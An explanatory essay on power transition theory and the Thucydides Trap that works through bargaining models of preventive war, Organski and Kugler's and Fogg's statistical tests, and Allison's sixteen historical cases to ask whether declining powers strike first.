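# Power transition theory, the Thucydides Trap and whether declining parties strike first

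## Why an expected loss of power can be a reason to attack

Power transition theory is the area of international relations research about what happens when a rising state catches up with and overtakes the leading one. Its popular version is the Thucydides Trap, named after the Greek historian who traced the war between Sparta and Athens to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Researchers disagree about who starts the fighting. Some expect the rising state to attack because it wants a share that matches its new strength. Others expect the declining party to attack first because it may never again have as good a chance of winning.

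The idea that decline is a reason to attack applies to any two parties that can hurt each other, not only great powers. A declining party expects to be weaker relative to the other in the future than it is now. It can be the stronger or the weaker of the two today, and it can even be growing, as long as the other side is growing faster. The rising party expects to gain relative power. The declining party can have a reason to attack even if the rising party never overtakes it, because a strong state can lose much of its bargaining leverage while remaining the stronger.

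A preventive attack aims to stop a future loss of relative power when no enemy attack is imminent. A party attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack. Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, illustrates the difference with two Israeli air raids. The bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb. The strike on Egypt's airfields in 1967 was preemptive. Levy writes in *Preventive War* (2011) that a state that preempts would usually prefer no war at all, while a state that acts preventively wants a war soon because it expects a worse one later. The preventive state may still want the other side to fire first, and may provoke it to do so, since the victim of an attack finds it easier to win support at home and abroad.

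### Better now than later

Fear of decline is common, but war is rare. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) treats expected decline as creating a motive for war, which can be strong or weak and which other considerations can outweigh. The motive's strength depends on four things that leaders expect: how fast their military position will worsen, how far behind they will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely they are to win a war now with losses they can accept.

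An expected loss of power is a stronger reason to attack when leaders think a later war is likely. Leaders who are sure that the rival will attack in five years are choosing between two wars, and they have reason to pick the one with better odds. Leaders who think a later war unlikely are choosing between a certain war now and a somewhat worse bargain in the future, so their decision depends on how much worse the bargain would be. Levy's example of leaders who expected war anyway is Frederick the Great, who thought it inevitable when he opened the Seven Years' War in Europe in 1756. Israel's leaders held a similar belief after Czechoslovakia agreed to sell arms to Egypt in 1955. They expected a second round of fighting in any case, and they had failed to get matching weapons from France or the United States. They attacked in Sinai in 1956.

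The Israeli case also shows that a declining party's alternatives matter. It can look for allies, buy weapons or try to revive its economy. Levy suspects that great powers dislike trusting their long-term safety to allies, and economic revival is slow. A rapid shift adds to the danger because it leaves less time for any of these remedies, and because leaders tend to read its speed as a sign of how strong the rival will eventually become. A shift is more alarming if it looks permanent rather than temporary, or if it carries the rival over a threshold rather than happening gradually. The clearest example of a threshold is a first nuclear weapon.

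The losses and risks of fighting now are reasons not to attack. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. Weak states seldom attack preventively, because they would probably lose. A state with an enormous lead also has little reason to, since its rival will not threaten it for a long time. The motive should be strongest for states between these extremes.

How leaders respond to expected decline depends partly on their attitude to risk, and the evidence Levy collects on this is mixed. In psychology experiments, people gamble to avoid a sure loss when they would not gamble for an equal gain, which should make leaders of declining states reckless. But a politician who starts a war suffers personally if it goes badly, while the consequences of waiting may fall on a successor. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought it very uncharacteristic of politicians to stake everything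 on a speculative long-term gain. Nobody has a good way to measure which tendency is stronger, even in a single historical case.

Levy prefers not to use the term "preventive war" because it combines a cause and its effect. He can think of no war for which the preventive motive was enough by itself. So when a historian shows that leaders worried about decline before they attacked, that worry may be only part of the explanation, even if the war would not have happened without it.

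### Why the rising party cannot simply promise restraint

War destroys things, so some peaceful division of whatever is at stake should leave both sides better off than fighting. The puzzle is why a rising party that fears a preventive attack doesn't offer the declining party a generous deal, now and for the future.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), answered that the offer would not be believable. States have no court or police force above them to enforce their agreements. Once the rising party has grown strong, it can get more by threatening to fight than the old deal gives it, so it will demand more, and both sides know this in advance. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, because one side cannot bind itself to keep a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

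A two-round model makes the argument exact. In each round, a declining party, A, and a rising party, B, divide a prize worth 1. If they fight in the first round, the winner takes the whole prize in both rounds. A would win a war in the first round with probability pH and a war in the second with a lower probability, pL. War reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, whichever round it happens in.

If A attacks today, it wins two prizes with probability pH and loses cA in the fighting, so on average it gets 2pH − cA.

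If A waits, B can fight in the second round and get 1 − pL on average, minus its costs, cB. So B will accept no less than 1 − pL − cB, whatever it promised in the first round. A can then get at most pL + cB in the second round. In the first round B is still weak and can make concessions on the spot, so no promise is needed, but it cannot hand over more than the entire prize, which is worth 1. The best peace A can hope for is therefore worth 1 + pL + cB over the two rounds.

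A attacks if war pays more than the best possible peace:

2pH − cA > 1 + pL + cB

Moving the terms around gives the test:

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1

If the left side is greater than 1, no deal can stop A from attacking. The table shows three cases in which the two sides split the costs of war equally.

| A's chance today (pH) | A's chance tomorrow (pL) | Total cost of war | A's payoff from attacking | A's best possible peace | Left side of the test | Result |
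|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | A attacks |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | A deal exists |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | A deal exists |

In the first case, war leaves A with 1.5 and B with 0.3, a total of 1.8 out of a possible 2. Both would do better by splitting the prize 0.8 to 0.2 in each round, which would give A 1.6 and B 0.4. But B could get 0.6 by fighting in the second round, so it would not stick to a share of 0.2. A knows this and attacks. A deal becomes workable if A's decline is milder (the second case) or war is more destructive (the third).

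The test leans toward peace because it assumes that A keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting in the second round. If B can dictate terms in that round, it will offer A only what A could get by fighting, pL − cA. The costs then cancel out, and A attacks whenever 2pH − pL is greater than 1, which rules out both of the deals in the table. A result below 1 in the original test therefore means that peace is possible, but whether the parties get it depends on who sets the second-round terms.

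Two rounds is also a very short future. In this version, A never attacks unless its chances today are better than even, because the other side can give it the whole first-round prize, which is half of everything at stake. If A's chance of winning is 0.5 today and 0.3 later, and total costs are 0.2, the test gives 0.5, well below the 1 needed for an attack. If ten rounds follow the shift instead of one, the same calculation gives 2.3 and A attacks, because the first-round prize can't make up for ten rounds of worse bargains.

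Fearon's own model has infinitely many rounds, and the rising state makes all the demands. The declining state attacks if δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)², where p1 is the rising state's chance of winning now, p2 is its chance from the next round on, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the discount factor, or how much a party values the next round relative to this one. When δ is 0.9, the cost of war is multiplied by only 0.01, so it takes a very high cost to keep patient parties at peace.

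In Fearon's account, the declining party attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. He illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would never have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a much harder bargain. The argument does not require either side to be greedy or to misjudge the other's intentions. The model assumes that both sides understand each other perfectly. This is a strong assumption, and it fails most obviously when a state arms in secret, but the result shows that better communication alone would not solve the problem.

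An outside power that could enforce the deal would remove the difficulty. The declining party could also remove it by committing to fight in the second round rather than accept harsher terms, but it would have the same trouble making that commitment believable. The remedy with the most historical precedent is for the rising party to give away some of its new strength. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too, a practice known as "compensation", which Fearon interprets as a way of reducing the rivals' reason to attack.

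### How large a shift, and how fast

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalized Fearon's result to any situation in which two parties divide a stream of benefits, neither can commit to future divisions, each can use force to lock in a share, force destroys part of the stream, and the shares they could lock in change over time. Powell found this structure in existing models of coups and civil wars as well as wars between states.

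The reasoning follows the two-round model. The rising party can offer at most everything in the current period, plus whatever will remain later after it takes what it could then win by force. If that total is less than the declining party can secure by fighting now, the declining party fights. Equivalently, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount that peace saves. The two-round test is a special case of this condition and can be written as 2pH − pL − 1 > cA + cB, where the left side is the growth in what B could get by force and the right side is what a war would waste. In the first row of the table, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.2.

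For patient parties, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys and Δ is the rise in the rising party's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the declining party attacks only if the shift is greater than 0.25. If war would destroy only a tenth, a shift of about 0.11 is enough. Unlike Fearon, Powell assumes that war destroys a share of all future benefits, so the loss does not become negligible as the parties become more patient.

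Powell's condition also explains preemption. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Whoever keeps talking gives the other the chance to shoot first, which is a sudden shift in power. If the advantage of striking first is large compared with the damage from fighting, no agreement is safe. Fearon doubts that this often causes a war by itself, since the states usually had the same weapons while they were at peace before the crisis. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of acceptable deals when something else has already gone wrong.

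Conceding something that is itself a source of strength, like the Golan Heights, can also shift power. If each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, the parties can keep bargaining without a war. The danger comes from conceding a mountain pass or a river line that changes each side's chance of winning all at once. In Powell's version, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause a war, where d is the fraction that war destroys. This threshold is again 0.25 if war destroys a fifth.

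The declining party can be a government rather than a whole state. Powell describes a government that is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins than if it settles. Its domestic opponents would gain from peace and might promise it a share of the gains, but they cannot bind themselves to keep that promise once they are in power. The government may then choose a war that is bad for the country. Powell also describes a route to war that needs no shift in power. A state that must spend money every year to deter a rival may decide that a single war is cheaper.

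Slow shifts in power can also cause war if they continue for long enough, as Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017). This corrects a quick reading of Powell's condition, which suggests that slow decline is safe because no single step is larger than what peace saves. Suppose the rising party's chance of winning climbs from 0.2 to 0.7 in ten steps of 0.05, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Each step is far below Powell's threshold of 0.25. But by fighting at the start, the declining party can expect 0.64 of the prize per round forever (a 0.8 chance of winning, times the 0.8 of the prize that survives the war). If it waits, it can get at most the entire prize for ten rounds and then 0.44 per round, because by then the rising party could take 0.56 by force.

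The declining party's patience determines whether ten good rounds make up for the poor ones that follow. War is worth 0.64 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the peaceful path averages about 0.80, so a deal can hold. With a discount factor of 0.99, it averages about 0.49, and no series of concessions can match the value of war. For parties who care a lot about the distant future, the speed of a decline therefore matters less and its total size matters more. Real leaders may not look that far ahead, which is one reason to think that fast shifts are more dangerous in practice.

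### The declines that nobody counts

These models describe when an attack would be rational, but not how often those conditions hold. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, that wouldn't show that declining powers usually attack, because he looked only at wars and left out declines that didn't lead to one. Ten preventive wars would suggest a high risk of attack if there had been twelve serious declines in the period, but a much lower one if there had been two hundred.

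Randall Schweller (1992) observed in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that power shifts have only sometimes led to war. The United States overtook Britain without a war between them, and it did not attack to stop either the Soviet Union or China from getting the bomb. Other peaceful declines may be harder to notice than wars, because they may leave only a few worried memoranda or a concession that looks like ordinary diplomacy.

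Declines are hard to list properly. Statistical studies usually measure power by the size of armies, economies and populations. Levy points out that these figures miss many of the sudden changes that frightened leaders most, such as the Czech arms sale to Egypt or the completion of Russia's railway across Siberia, which worried Japan before it attacked in 1904. The decline that leaders expected also matters, and it may differ from the one that took place.

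The wars are also hard to classify. A government bent on conquest may claim that it had to act before its enemy grew too strong. A government that wants a preventive war may manoeuvre the other side into shooting first, so a list of attackers will include the wrong side. As Levy notes, the two sides' behaviour can look exactly the same in either case, and only evidence about what the leaders wanted can distinguish the two cases. Any estimate of the base rate, meaning how often decline is followed by attack, has to start from a list of declines chosen without regard to which ones ended in war.

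## Organski and Kugler's test: wars when a challenger overtakes the leader

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in a 1958 textbook, *World Politics*. He pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with a single dominant nation at the top, the great powers just below it and everyone else further down. In his account, the dominant nation and its friends are satisfied with the international order because they arranged it to suit themselves. Trouble comes from a state that grew strong after the benefits had been shared out. It had no part in making the order, and the dominant nation will concede only a small share of the benefits. If the state is still growing, it can hope to take the rest.

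Organski thought peace was safest when the satisfied states were far stronger than the dissatisfied ones. Danger begins as a dissatisfied great power approaches parity with the leader. He expected the challenger to start the war while it was still weaker than the leader. A rising state that likes the existing order has little reason to fight, which is how the theory explains why the United States overtook Britain peacefully.

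Balance-of-power theorists had long believed nearly the opposite. Organski and Jacek Kugler summarize that view in *The War Ledger* (1981). It holds that equal strength keeps the peace and that the likely aggressor is a state that has pulled ahead. States restore equality by making and breaking alliances, because they can't do much to raise their own strength. Organski and Kugler rejected this last assumption. They thought a state's power came mainly from its population, its productivity and its government's ability to collect taxes and raise armies. When a populous country industrializes, its rivals may not be able to make up the difference by finding new allies.

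In Organski's theory, the leading state mostly waits to be challenged. Robert Gilpin gave it a more active part in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, the costs of running the international system grow faster than the leader's income. It can try to raise more revenue, cut its commitments and spending (retrenchment), or destroy the challenger while the leader is still strong enough. Gilpin and Organski agree that uneven growth leads to major wars, but they give different reasons to expect the first attack.

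### Twenty pairs of states

Organski and Kugler tested the theory on the years 1860 to 1975, divided into periods of roughly twenty years. They measured power by gross national product, the value of everything a country produces in a year. Their main test covered pairs of "contenders", the few states strong enough to compete for the leading position. They treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger one's product, and as an overtaking pair if one also passed the other during the period. They counted only the largest wars between major powers: the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and the two world wars.

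| Pair of contenders during the period | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtakes the other | 5 | 5 |

All five entries for war fall among the ten overtakings. If the entries were spread at random across the twenty pairs of states, this would happen about 1.6 percent of the time. But the five entries come from only four wars, so at least one war is counted more than once. If they amount to three independent events, the probability of this pattern occurring at random rises to about 11 percent.

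The base rates are also imprecise. Five wars in ten overtakings are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent, even if we treat every pair as independent. Zero wars in the other ten pairs could easily happen with a true rate of 20 percent. The table supports at most the conclusion that overtaking made a major war more likely among the strongest states, and that half of the overtakings passed without one.

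De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) note in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities* that Organski and Kugler found support for their theory only among the contenders, not among the other major powers. The table also records only whether a pair fought, not which side started the war. Its figures would be the same if the declining leader had started all five wars, as in Gilpin's account.

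### Before or after the overtaking

The timing of the wars is indirect evidence of which side attacked first. A declining leader that attacks to stop its rival should do so before being overtaken, while it still has the advantage, whereas a rising state that can choose its moment should prefer to attack afterwards. Organski originally expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, but he and Kugler concluded from their data that the wars came after the overtaking.

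This counts against the idea that leaders strike first, but also against Organski's own account. A challenger that attacks after overtaking the leader is the stronger side, which doesn't fit his claim that the weaker party is the aggressor. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) assessed the theory's development by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who asked whether changes to a theory lead to new discoveries or merely protect it from contrary evidence. They considered its extension to regional groups of states a real advance, but saw signs of degeneration in its treatment of when wars start and who starts them.

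Measuring power by national product may also misdate the overtaking. Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, point out that declining powers tend to look for allies, so the real transition can come after the rising state has passed its rival in domestic strength. Their statistical analysis indicated that a measure of a state's power has to include the support it can expect from allies. A war that began after the challenger overtook the leader in national product may therefore have begun before it did so in the balance the generals cared about, which included allies. In that case, the declining side could still have been acting on a closing opportunity.

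### Why a rising state would not wait

Probably the most obvious objection to Organski's theory is that attacking early seems like a mistake for a state that is growing stronger every year. The theory's defenders can answer that waiting also has a disadvantage, because a dissatisfied state has to live under the old order in the meantime.

A small example shows when this answer works. Suppose a rising state cares about the next forty years. Winning a war would give it benefits worth 1 per year, and losing would give it nothing. Its chance of winning is 0.5 today and will be 0.6 in ten years, and a war costs the same whenever it happens. Before the costs of war, the state gets an average of 0.5 × 40 = 20 if it attacks now. If it waits ten years and then attacks, it gets whatever the existing order gives it in those years, plus an average of 0.6 × 30 = 18 from the war.

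A fairly satisfied state, which gets 0.3 per year from the existing order, expects 21 from waiting and has no reason to attack now. A state that gets only 0.1 per year expects 19 from waiting, so it does better by attacking now. Dissatisfaction can therefore make an early attack rational, but only if waiting would raise the state's chance of winning modestly. If that chance were to reach 0.7 in ten years, even the dissatisfied state would wait.

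In this example, the leader could also prevent the attack with a small concession. If it raised the challenger's share from 0.1 to slightly more than 0.2, waiting would become the challenger's better choice. Kim and Morrow make a general version of this criticism. States should demand changes whenever they expect to gain from doing so, and a leader that can see its rival growing should grant those demands as the balance shifts. Grievances then cannot build up over decades and lead to war at parity.

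Organski and Kugler took it as a fact that leaders usually concede only a small part of their advantages. They may well be right, but this behavior needs an explanation. One possible reason is the commitment problem, since a concession can itself make the challenger stronger.

Another defence is that the rising state may not expect to keep rising. Michael Beckley argued in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) that fast-growing states have become aggressive when they realized that they would not catch their rivals without drastic action. This would explain an early attack, but it also supports the view that declining parties strike first, because a state that expects to fall back from its peak is a declining party. Evidence that a "rising power" attacked first is ambiguous unless we know what its leaders expected to happen next.

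### Other measures and other explanations

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, raised serious objections to Organski and Kugler's procedure and designed a new test. They concluded that transitions predicted war among all the major powers, a much broader result than the original. However, they had changed the method, the measure of power and the list of major powers, so it was hard to know which change had strengthened the result.

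De Soysa, Oneal and Park repeated the analysis using gross domestic product and the Composite Index of National Capabilities, which combines a state's military spending and personnel, total and urban population, energy use, and iron and steel production. They also varied the set of major powers. They found substantial support for the theory, but the strength of that support depended on how they measured power and which states they included. These choices can matter a great deal because there are so few overtakings. Counting the United States as a contender in the nineteenth century adds a peaceful overtaking of Britain. That overtaking dates to 1941 if power is measured by William Thompson's figures on capital warships, about seventy years later than if it is measured by national product.

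The composite index can produce an overtaking when neither state has changed. It averages a state's shares of the total for each component, so the result depends on which other states are in the group. Suppose steel and population are the only components, and A and B are the only states. A has 60 units of steel and 30 of population, while B has 40 of steel and 70 of population, so A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.55. If a third state then joins with 300 units of population and no steel, A's score becomes about 0.34 and B's about 0.29, so A has "overtaken" B. An error like this could hide a real connection between transitions and war or create a false one.

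Kim and Morrow doubted that the moment of overtaking was special. In their model, a predictable shift in power has the same effect on a state's demands whether it takes that state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's strength. How the two sides judge the changing risks of war matters more. Over most of the range they examined, the rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk well, dislikes the existing settlement and expects to lose little in a war. If they are right, parity alone is a poor warning sign, and a dissatisfied state that tolerates risk could be dangerous well before reaching it.

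The expected cost of war creates a further problem for the theory, since Organski and Kugler wanted to explain the largest wars. Kim and Morrow argue that no state starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, and the First World War with an Austrian attack on Serbia. Both grew because other powers joined in, each with its own stake. A power transition may cause the initial small war, but that war becomes general only through alliances and linked disputes. If this is right, a declining party's decision to attack can't be judged by the size of the war that followed, because it may have expected a much smaller one.

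### Who starts the war

Can and Chan's *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition?* (2022) found that, forty years after *The War Ledger*, scholars still disagreed about which side attacks.

Erik Fogg (2009) tried to count the attackers in his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*. He assembled yearly observations of nearly all pairs of states from 1821 to 2001. He then selected pairs that were close to equal on the composite index and scored as highly "relevant" to each other, based on distance, shared borders and the power of the larger state. The broad group contains pairs in the top tenth on both measures, and the narrow group those in the top twentieth. Fogg checked whether the side that started each war was "revisionist", meaning that the compilers of the conflict data judged that it wanted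 to change the status quo.

| Group | Yearly observations | Wars begun | Rate | Wars started by a revisionist state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 572,424 | 616 | 0.11% | not counted |
| Broad | 4,564 | 146 | 3.2% | 49% |
| Narrow | 1,152 | 51 | 4.4% | 53% |

Fogg concluded that wanting to change the status quo has little or no effect on which side starts a transition war. This appears to count against Organski's theory, which expects the dissatisfied challenger to start most of these wars. But the narrow group is small, so even if its wars are independent, a figure of 53 percent is compatible with a true share from about 39 to 67 percent.

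The definitions are a bigger problem. Fogg's groups require two states to be nearly equal, but neither has to be overtaking the other. He also counts any use of force as a war, so a border clash can have the same weight as the Second World War. "Revisionist" states aren't necessarily rising, since a state can want more territory while losing power, and some of the wars in the data had no revisionist on either side. The remaining half of the wars therefore can't be read as attacks by declining leaders.

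The high rates of war in the table are also weaker evidence about parity than they seem. Among the most relevant 1 percent of all pairs, whatever their balance of power, war began in about 5 percent of observations, slightly more than in the narrow group. Powerful neighbours fight more often than distant or weak states, and this alone could account for much of the gap between 0.11 percent and 4.4 percent.

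Fogg's own examples show how hard it is to name an attacker. He counts Britain's declaration of war on Germany in 1939 among the wars that a status quo power started. Britain did declare war first, but only after Germany had invaded Poland. Fogg reports that Douglas Lemke, who extended power transition theory to regional groups of states, argues that the rising state does not always declare the war but usually provokes it. That describes 1939 reasonably well. But a leader that attacks can nearly always point to a provocation, so Lemke's rule could be used to dismiss any evidence against the theory unless it specifies in advance what counts as provocation.

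A declining leader may also fail to attack because it doesn't recognize the danger in time. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that established powers have trouble identifying a future challenger, partly because a clever rising state accommodates the leader early on to avoid making an enemy. By the time its ambitions are clear, the leader may have missed the period when it could have stopped it easily. In the models of declining power, both sides know how the balance will change. If Duan is right, the leader often lacks that knowledge when it matters most, so we can infer little from its restraint about whether it would have attacked with better information.

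### Transitions that wars create

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject most of the theory. They find that no state has ordered the European or the wider international system in its own interest for long, so there has hardly ever been a leader of the kind Organski described. They also find that transitions are rare, mostly peaceful and seldom caused by different rates of economic growth. Wars between rising and dominant powers are infrequent too, and the two sides have not fought mainly over the rules of the international order.

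Their most damaging claim is that transitions more often result from wars than cause them. A war can ruin one great power and leave another on top, and a table built from twenty-year periods will then show the overtaking and the war together. Organski and Kugler's best defence is their finding that the wars came after the overtakings, but that finding depends on dating both events correctly in a handful of cases.

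*The War Ledger* contains another possible reply. Organski and Kugler studied how countries recover from major wars and found that the defeated countries made up their losses in less than two decades. After that, all the combatants were roughly where they would have been without the war. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor. If it holds generally, a war can reorder the great powers only temporarily, and lasting transitions must come from growth.

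The phoenix factor also weakens the case for a preventive attack. A declining leader that defeated its challenger would gain perhaps twenty years before the same problem returned, unless it dismembered the loser or kept it disarmed. Leaders may not have known this, and some would gladly have accepted twenty years. But it makes victory less valuable than in the simplest models of preventive war, which assume that winning removes the threat permanently.

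Lemke partly addressed the complaint that transitions are rare by studying regions, where smaller states have their own local leaders and challengers. Counting these local contests produces many more transitions than counting only contests for world leadership. Lemke found that local transitions were also associated with war. However, there are still only a few overtakings with which to test the claim about world leadership.

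## Allison's sixteen cases and the Thucydides Trap

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, looked for transitions over a much longer period. He revived the phrase "Thucydides Trap" in 2012; the novelist Herman Wouk had used a version of it for the Cold War in 1980. Allison published a count of cases in *The Atlantic* in 2015 and a book about the trap, *Destined for War*, in 2017. He claims that since about 1500 a rising power has threatened to displace a ruling power sixteen times, and that twelve of those contests ended in war.

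Allison's team summarizes all sixteen in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*. The four contests without a war are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s.

### How Allison's team chose the cases

The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains the method Allison's team used. The team first listed every rivalry between a major rising power and a major ruling power described in general histories, then compared these with specialist accounts. Where historians disagreed, it followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. A rivalry counts as a war if the fighting killed at least 1,000 people in a year.

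The team set no similar threshold for a shift in power. It points out that national power has no agreed measure, so it relied on historians' judgments. The leadership at stake could cover a region or a single domain, such as control of the seas. The list therefore includes both the struggle against Napoleon and a contest among allies over "political influence in Europe."

Critics suspect that a list drawn from history books will contain too many wars, since historians write more about rivalries that ended in war. Allison's team replies that the usual selection bias doesn't arise because it was looking for every case since 1500, not a sample. That is true only if the list is complete, and on the same page as this reply, the team asks readers to suggest more cases. If the histories had left out eight peaceful transitions, the rate of war would fall from 12 in 16, or 75 percent, to 12 in 24,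 or 50 percent.

Allison has no comparison group, so even a complete list of cases would not show whether transitions make war more likely. Organski and Kugler at least included pairs of states in which neither overtook the other. Some of Allison's cases also last so long that a war would be unsurprising even without a transition. The contest between France and Britain includes four wars between 1689 and 1763. If two rivals had a 15 percent chance of going to war in each decade, they would have a 73 percent chance of at least one war in eighty years, even if the balance of power never shifted.

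The cases also overlap. The Second World War appears twice, once for Germany and once for Japan. Germany is the rising power in four of the sixteen cases, and the Hapsburgs take part in three. If we treat the cases as independent anyway, twelve wars in sixteen are compatible with a true rate of war anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, notes that Allison acknowledges in his book's appendix that his work might not withstand statistical scrutiny.

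Despite the book's title, Allison does not claim that war is inevitable. According to the Belfer Center's *Destined for War* page, war is the most likely outcome when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, but the book aims to prevent a war between the United States and China. In the 2015 article, excerpted in Isegoria's *Thucydides's Trap* (2015), Allison wrote that avoiding war had required "huge, painful adjustments" from both sides.

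This makes the warning hard to test, because it is compatible with peace as well as war. In a review of *Destined for War*, Freedman (2017) recalls that Allison took the same approach in 2004, when he judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not. No attack came, which could mean that the danger was smaller than he thought or that people took precautions.

### Who attacked first in the twelve wars

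Allison counts a war the same way whichever side began it, and he always codes the ruling power as the declining party. The table below lists the opening moves, mostly from the case file's summaries.

| War | Ruling power | Rising power | Opening moves | First attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hapsburg-Valois wars, from 1521 | France | Hapsburgs | Francis I pushes allies to invade Navarre and Luxembourg | Ruling |
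| Ottoman-Hapsburg wars, from 1526 | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Suleiman attacks Hungary, then besieges Vienna | Rising |
| Thirty Years' War, Swedish part, 1630 | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Gustavus Adolphus lands on the German coast | Rising |
| Anglo-Dutch wars, from 1652 | Dutch Republic | England | England declares war after a clash at sea | Rising |
| Anglo-French wars, from 1689 | France | Britain | France crosses the Rhine; Britain joins a coalition against it | Unclear |
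| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars | Britain | France | France declares war on Austria in 1792 and on Britain in 1793 | Rising |
| Crimean War, 1853 | Britain and France | Russia | Russia occupies Ottoman lands; Britain and France declare war | Depends on the rule |
| Franco-Prussian War, 1870 | France | Prussia | France declares war after a Prussian provocation | Ruling |
| Japan's wars of 1894 and 1904 | China and Russia | Japan | Japan fights Chinese troops in Korea, later attacks Port Arthur | Rising |
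| First World War, 1914 | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | Germany declares war on Russia and France | Rising |
| Second World War in Europe, 1939 | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Germany invades Poland; Britain and France declare war | Depends on the rule |
| Pacific War, 1941 | United States | Japan | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor | Rising |

The rising power attacked first in seven of the twelve wars. The ruling power clearly attacked first in two, both times France. Charles of Spain's election as Holy Roman emperor in 1519 threatened to surround France with Hapsburg lands, and Francis I immediately predicted war with him. Dale Copeland, a political scientist whom the Belfer Center cites, considers France's attack a deliberate preventive war.

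France's decline before 1870 was faster and easier to see. Prussia had a third of France's population in 1820 and nearly four-fifths by 1870. Its army was a third larger than France's, and its iron and steel production rose within ten years from half of France's to more than France's. French leaders still thought they could win, and that they had to fight before Prussia grew stronger. But Bismarck also wanted a war, to scare the southern German states into joining Prussia, and he doctored a press dispatch to provoke one. France, the declining party, therefore attacked first in a war that Prussia had worked to bring about. Neither Francis I nor Napoleon III gained by attacking first, since both ended up as prisoners of the enemy.

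In both the Crimean War and the European war of 1939, the rising power used force against a third country, and Britain and France then declared war on it. The ruling powers struck first in both wars if striking first means attacking the rival itself, but the rising powers did if it means using force first. Either definition is defensible, provided the same one is used for both wars. The Anglo-French case is even harder to classify, because Louis XIV's troops crossed the Rhine in 1688, before William of Orange had taken the English throne and brought England into the coalition against Louis.

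In *There is no Thucydides Trap*, Waldron, a historian of China, reads the cases of 1904, 1941 and the 1930s as evidence against Allison. Japan attacked Russia and later the United States, and the powers that Hitler threatened could not form an alliance. Waldron is right about who attacked, but Allison gives the same account in his summaries. Allison claims only that such rivalries tend to end in war, so a war started by the rising side is consistent with his claim. Waldron's examples are stronger evidence against the version in Porter's (2022) defense of the trap, in which the established power is tempted to use its "waning military preponderance" to suppress the challenger. Most of the ruling powers in the table did not do that.

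### Japan's attack on Russia in 1904

The Russo-Japanese War shows that whether a power appears to be declining can depend heavily on the period we measure. Allison codes Russia as a ruling power in East Asia and Japan as the rising one, which is plainly correct over several decades. Japan's national product almost tripled between 1885 and 1899, and the military's share of its budget rose from 19 percent in 1880 to 31 percent in 1890.

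Japan defeated China in 1895 and won territory in southeast Manchuria, but Russia, France and Germany forced it to return the territory. Over the next ten years Japan nearly tripled its naval personnel and increased its army personnel ninefold. In 1902 it allied with Britain to prevent another European intervention. It then tried to negotiate the withdrawal of Russian troops from Manchuria. When that failed, it launched a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in February 1904. The war lasted a year and a half and ended with Russia's full withdrawal from Manchuria.

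On this coding, the declining party did not strike first. Russia had limited Japan's gains in 1895 through diplomacy, which demanded far less of it than a war would have. It had little reason to hurry, because its railway across Siberia, begun in 1891, would make it easier to move troops to the Pacific. The railway also gave Japan a reason to act soon. According to the Belfer Center, the Japanese emperor feared that Russia would use it to intervene in Korea and perhaps invade Japan.

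Japan could therefore expect to be stronger than Russia in twenty years but weaker in Manchuria in two. The second expectation probably mattered more to a decision about when to attack. The loss was also unusually certain, since anyone could follow a railway's progress. In the bargaining models' terms, Japan was the declining party over the shorter period, although Allison lists it as the rising power.

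Japan had motives besides the railway. Its government had been preparing for war with Russia since the humiliation of 1895, and if Japan was bent on expansion, it might have attacked as soon as its forces were ready, even if Russia had not been building the railway.

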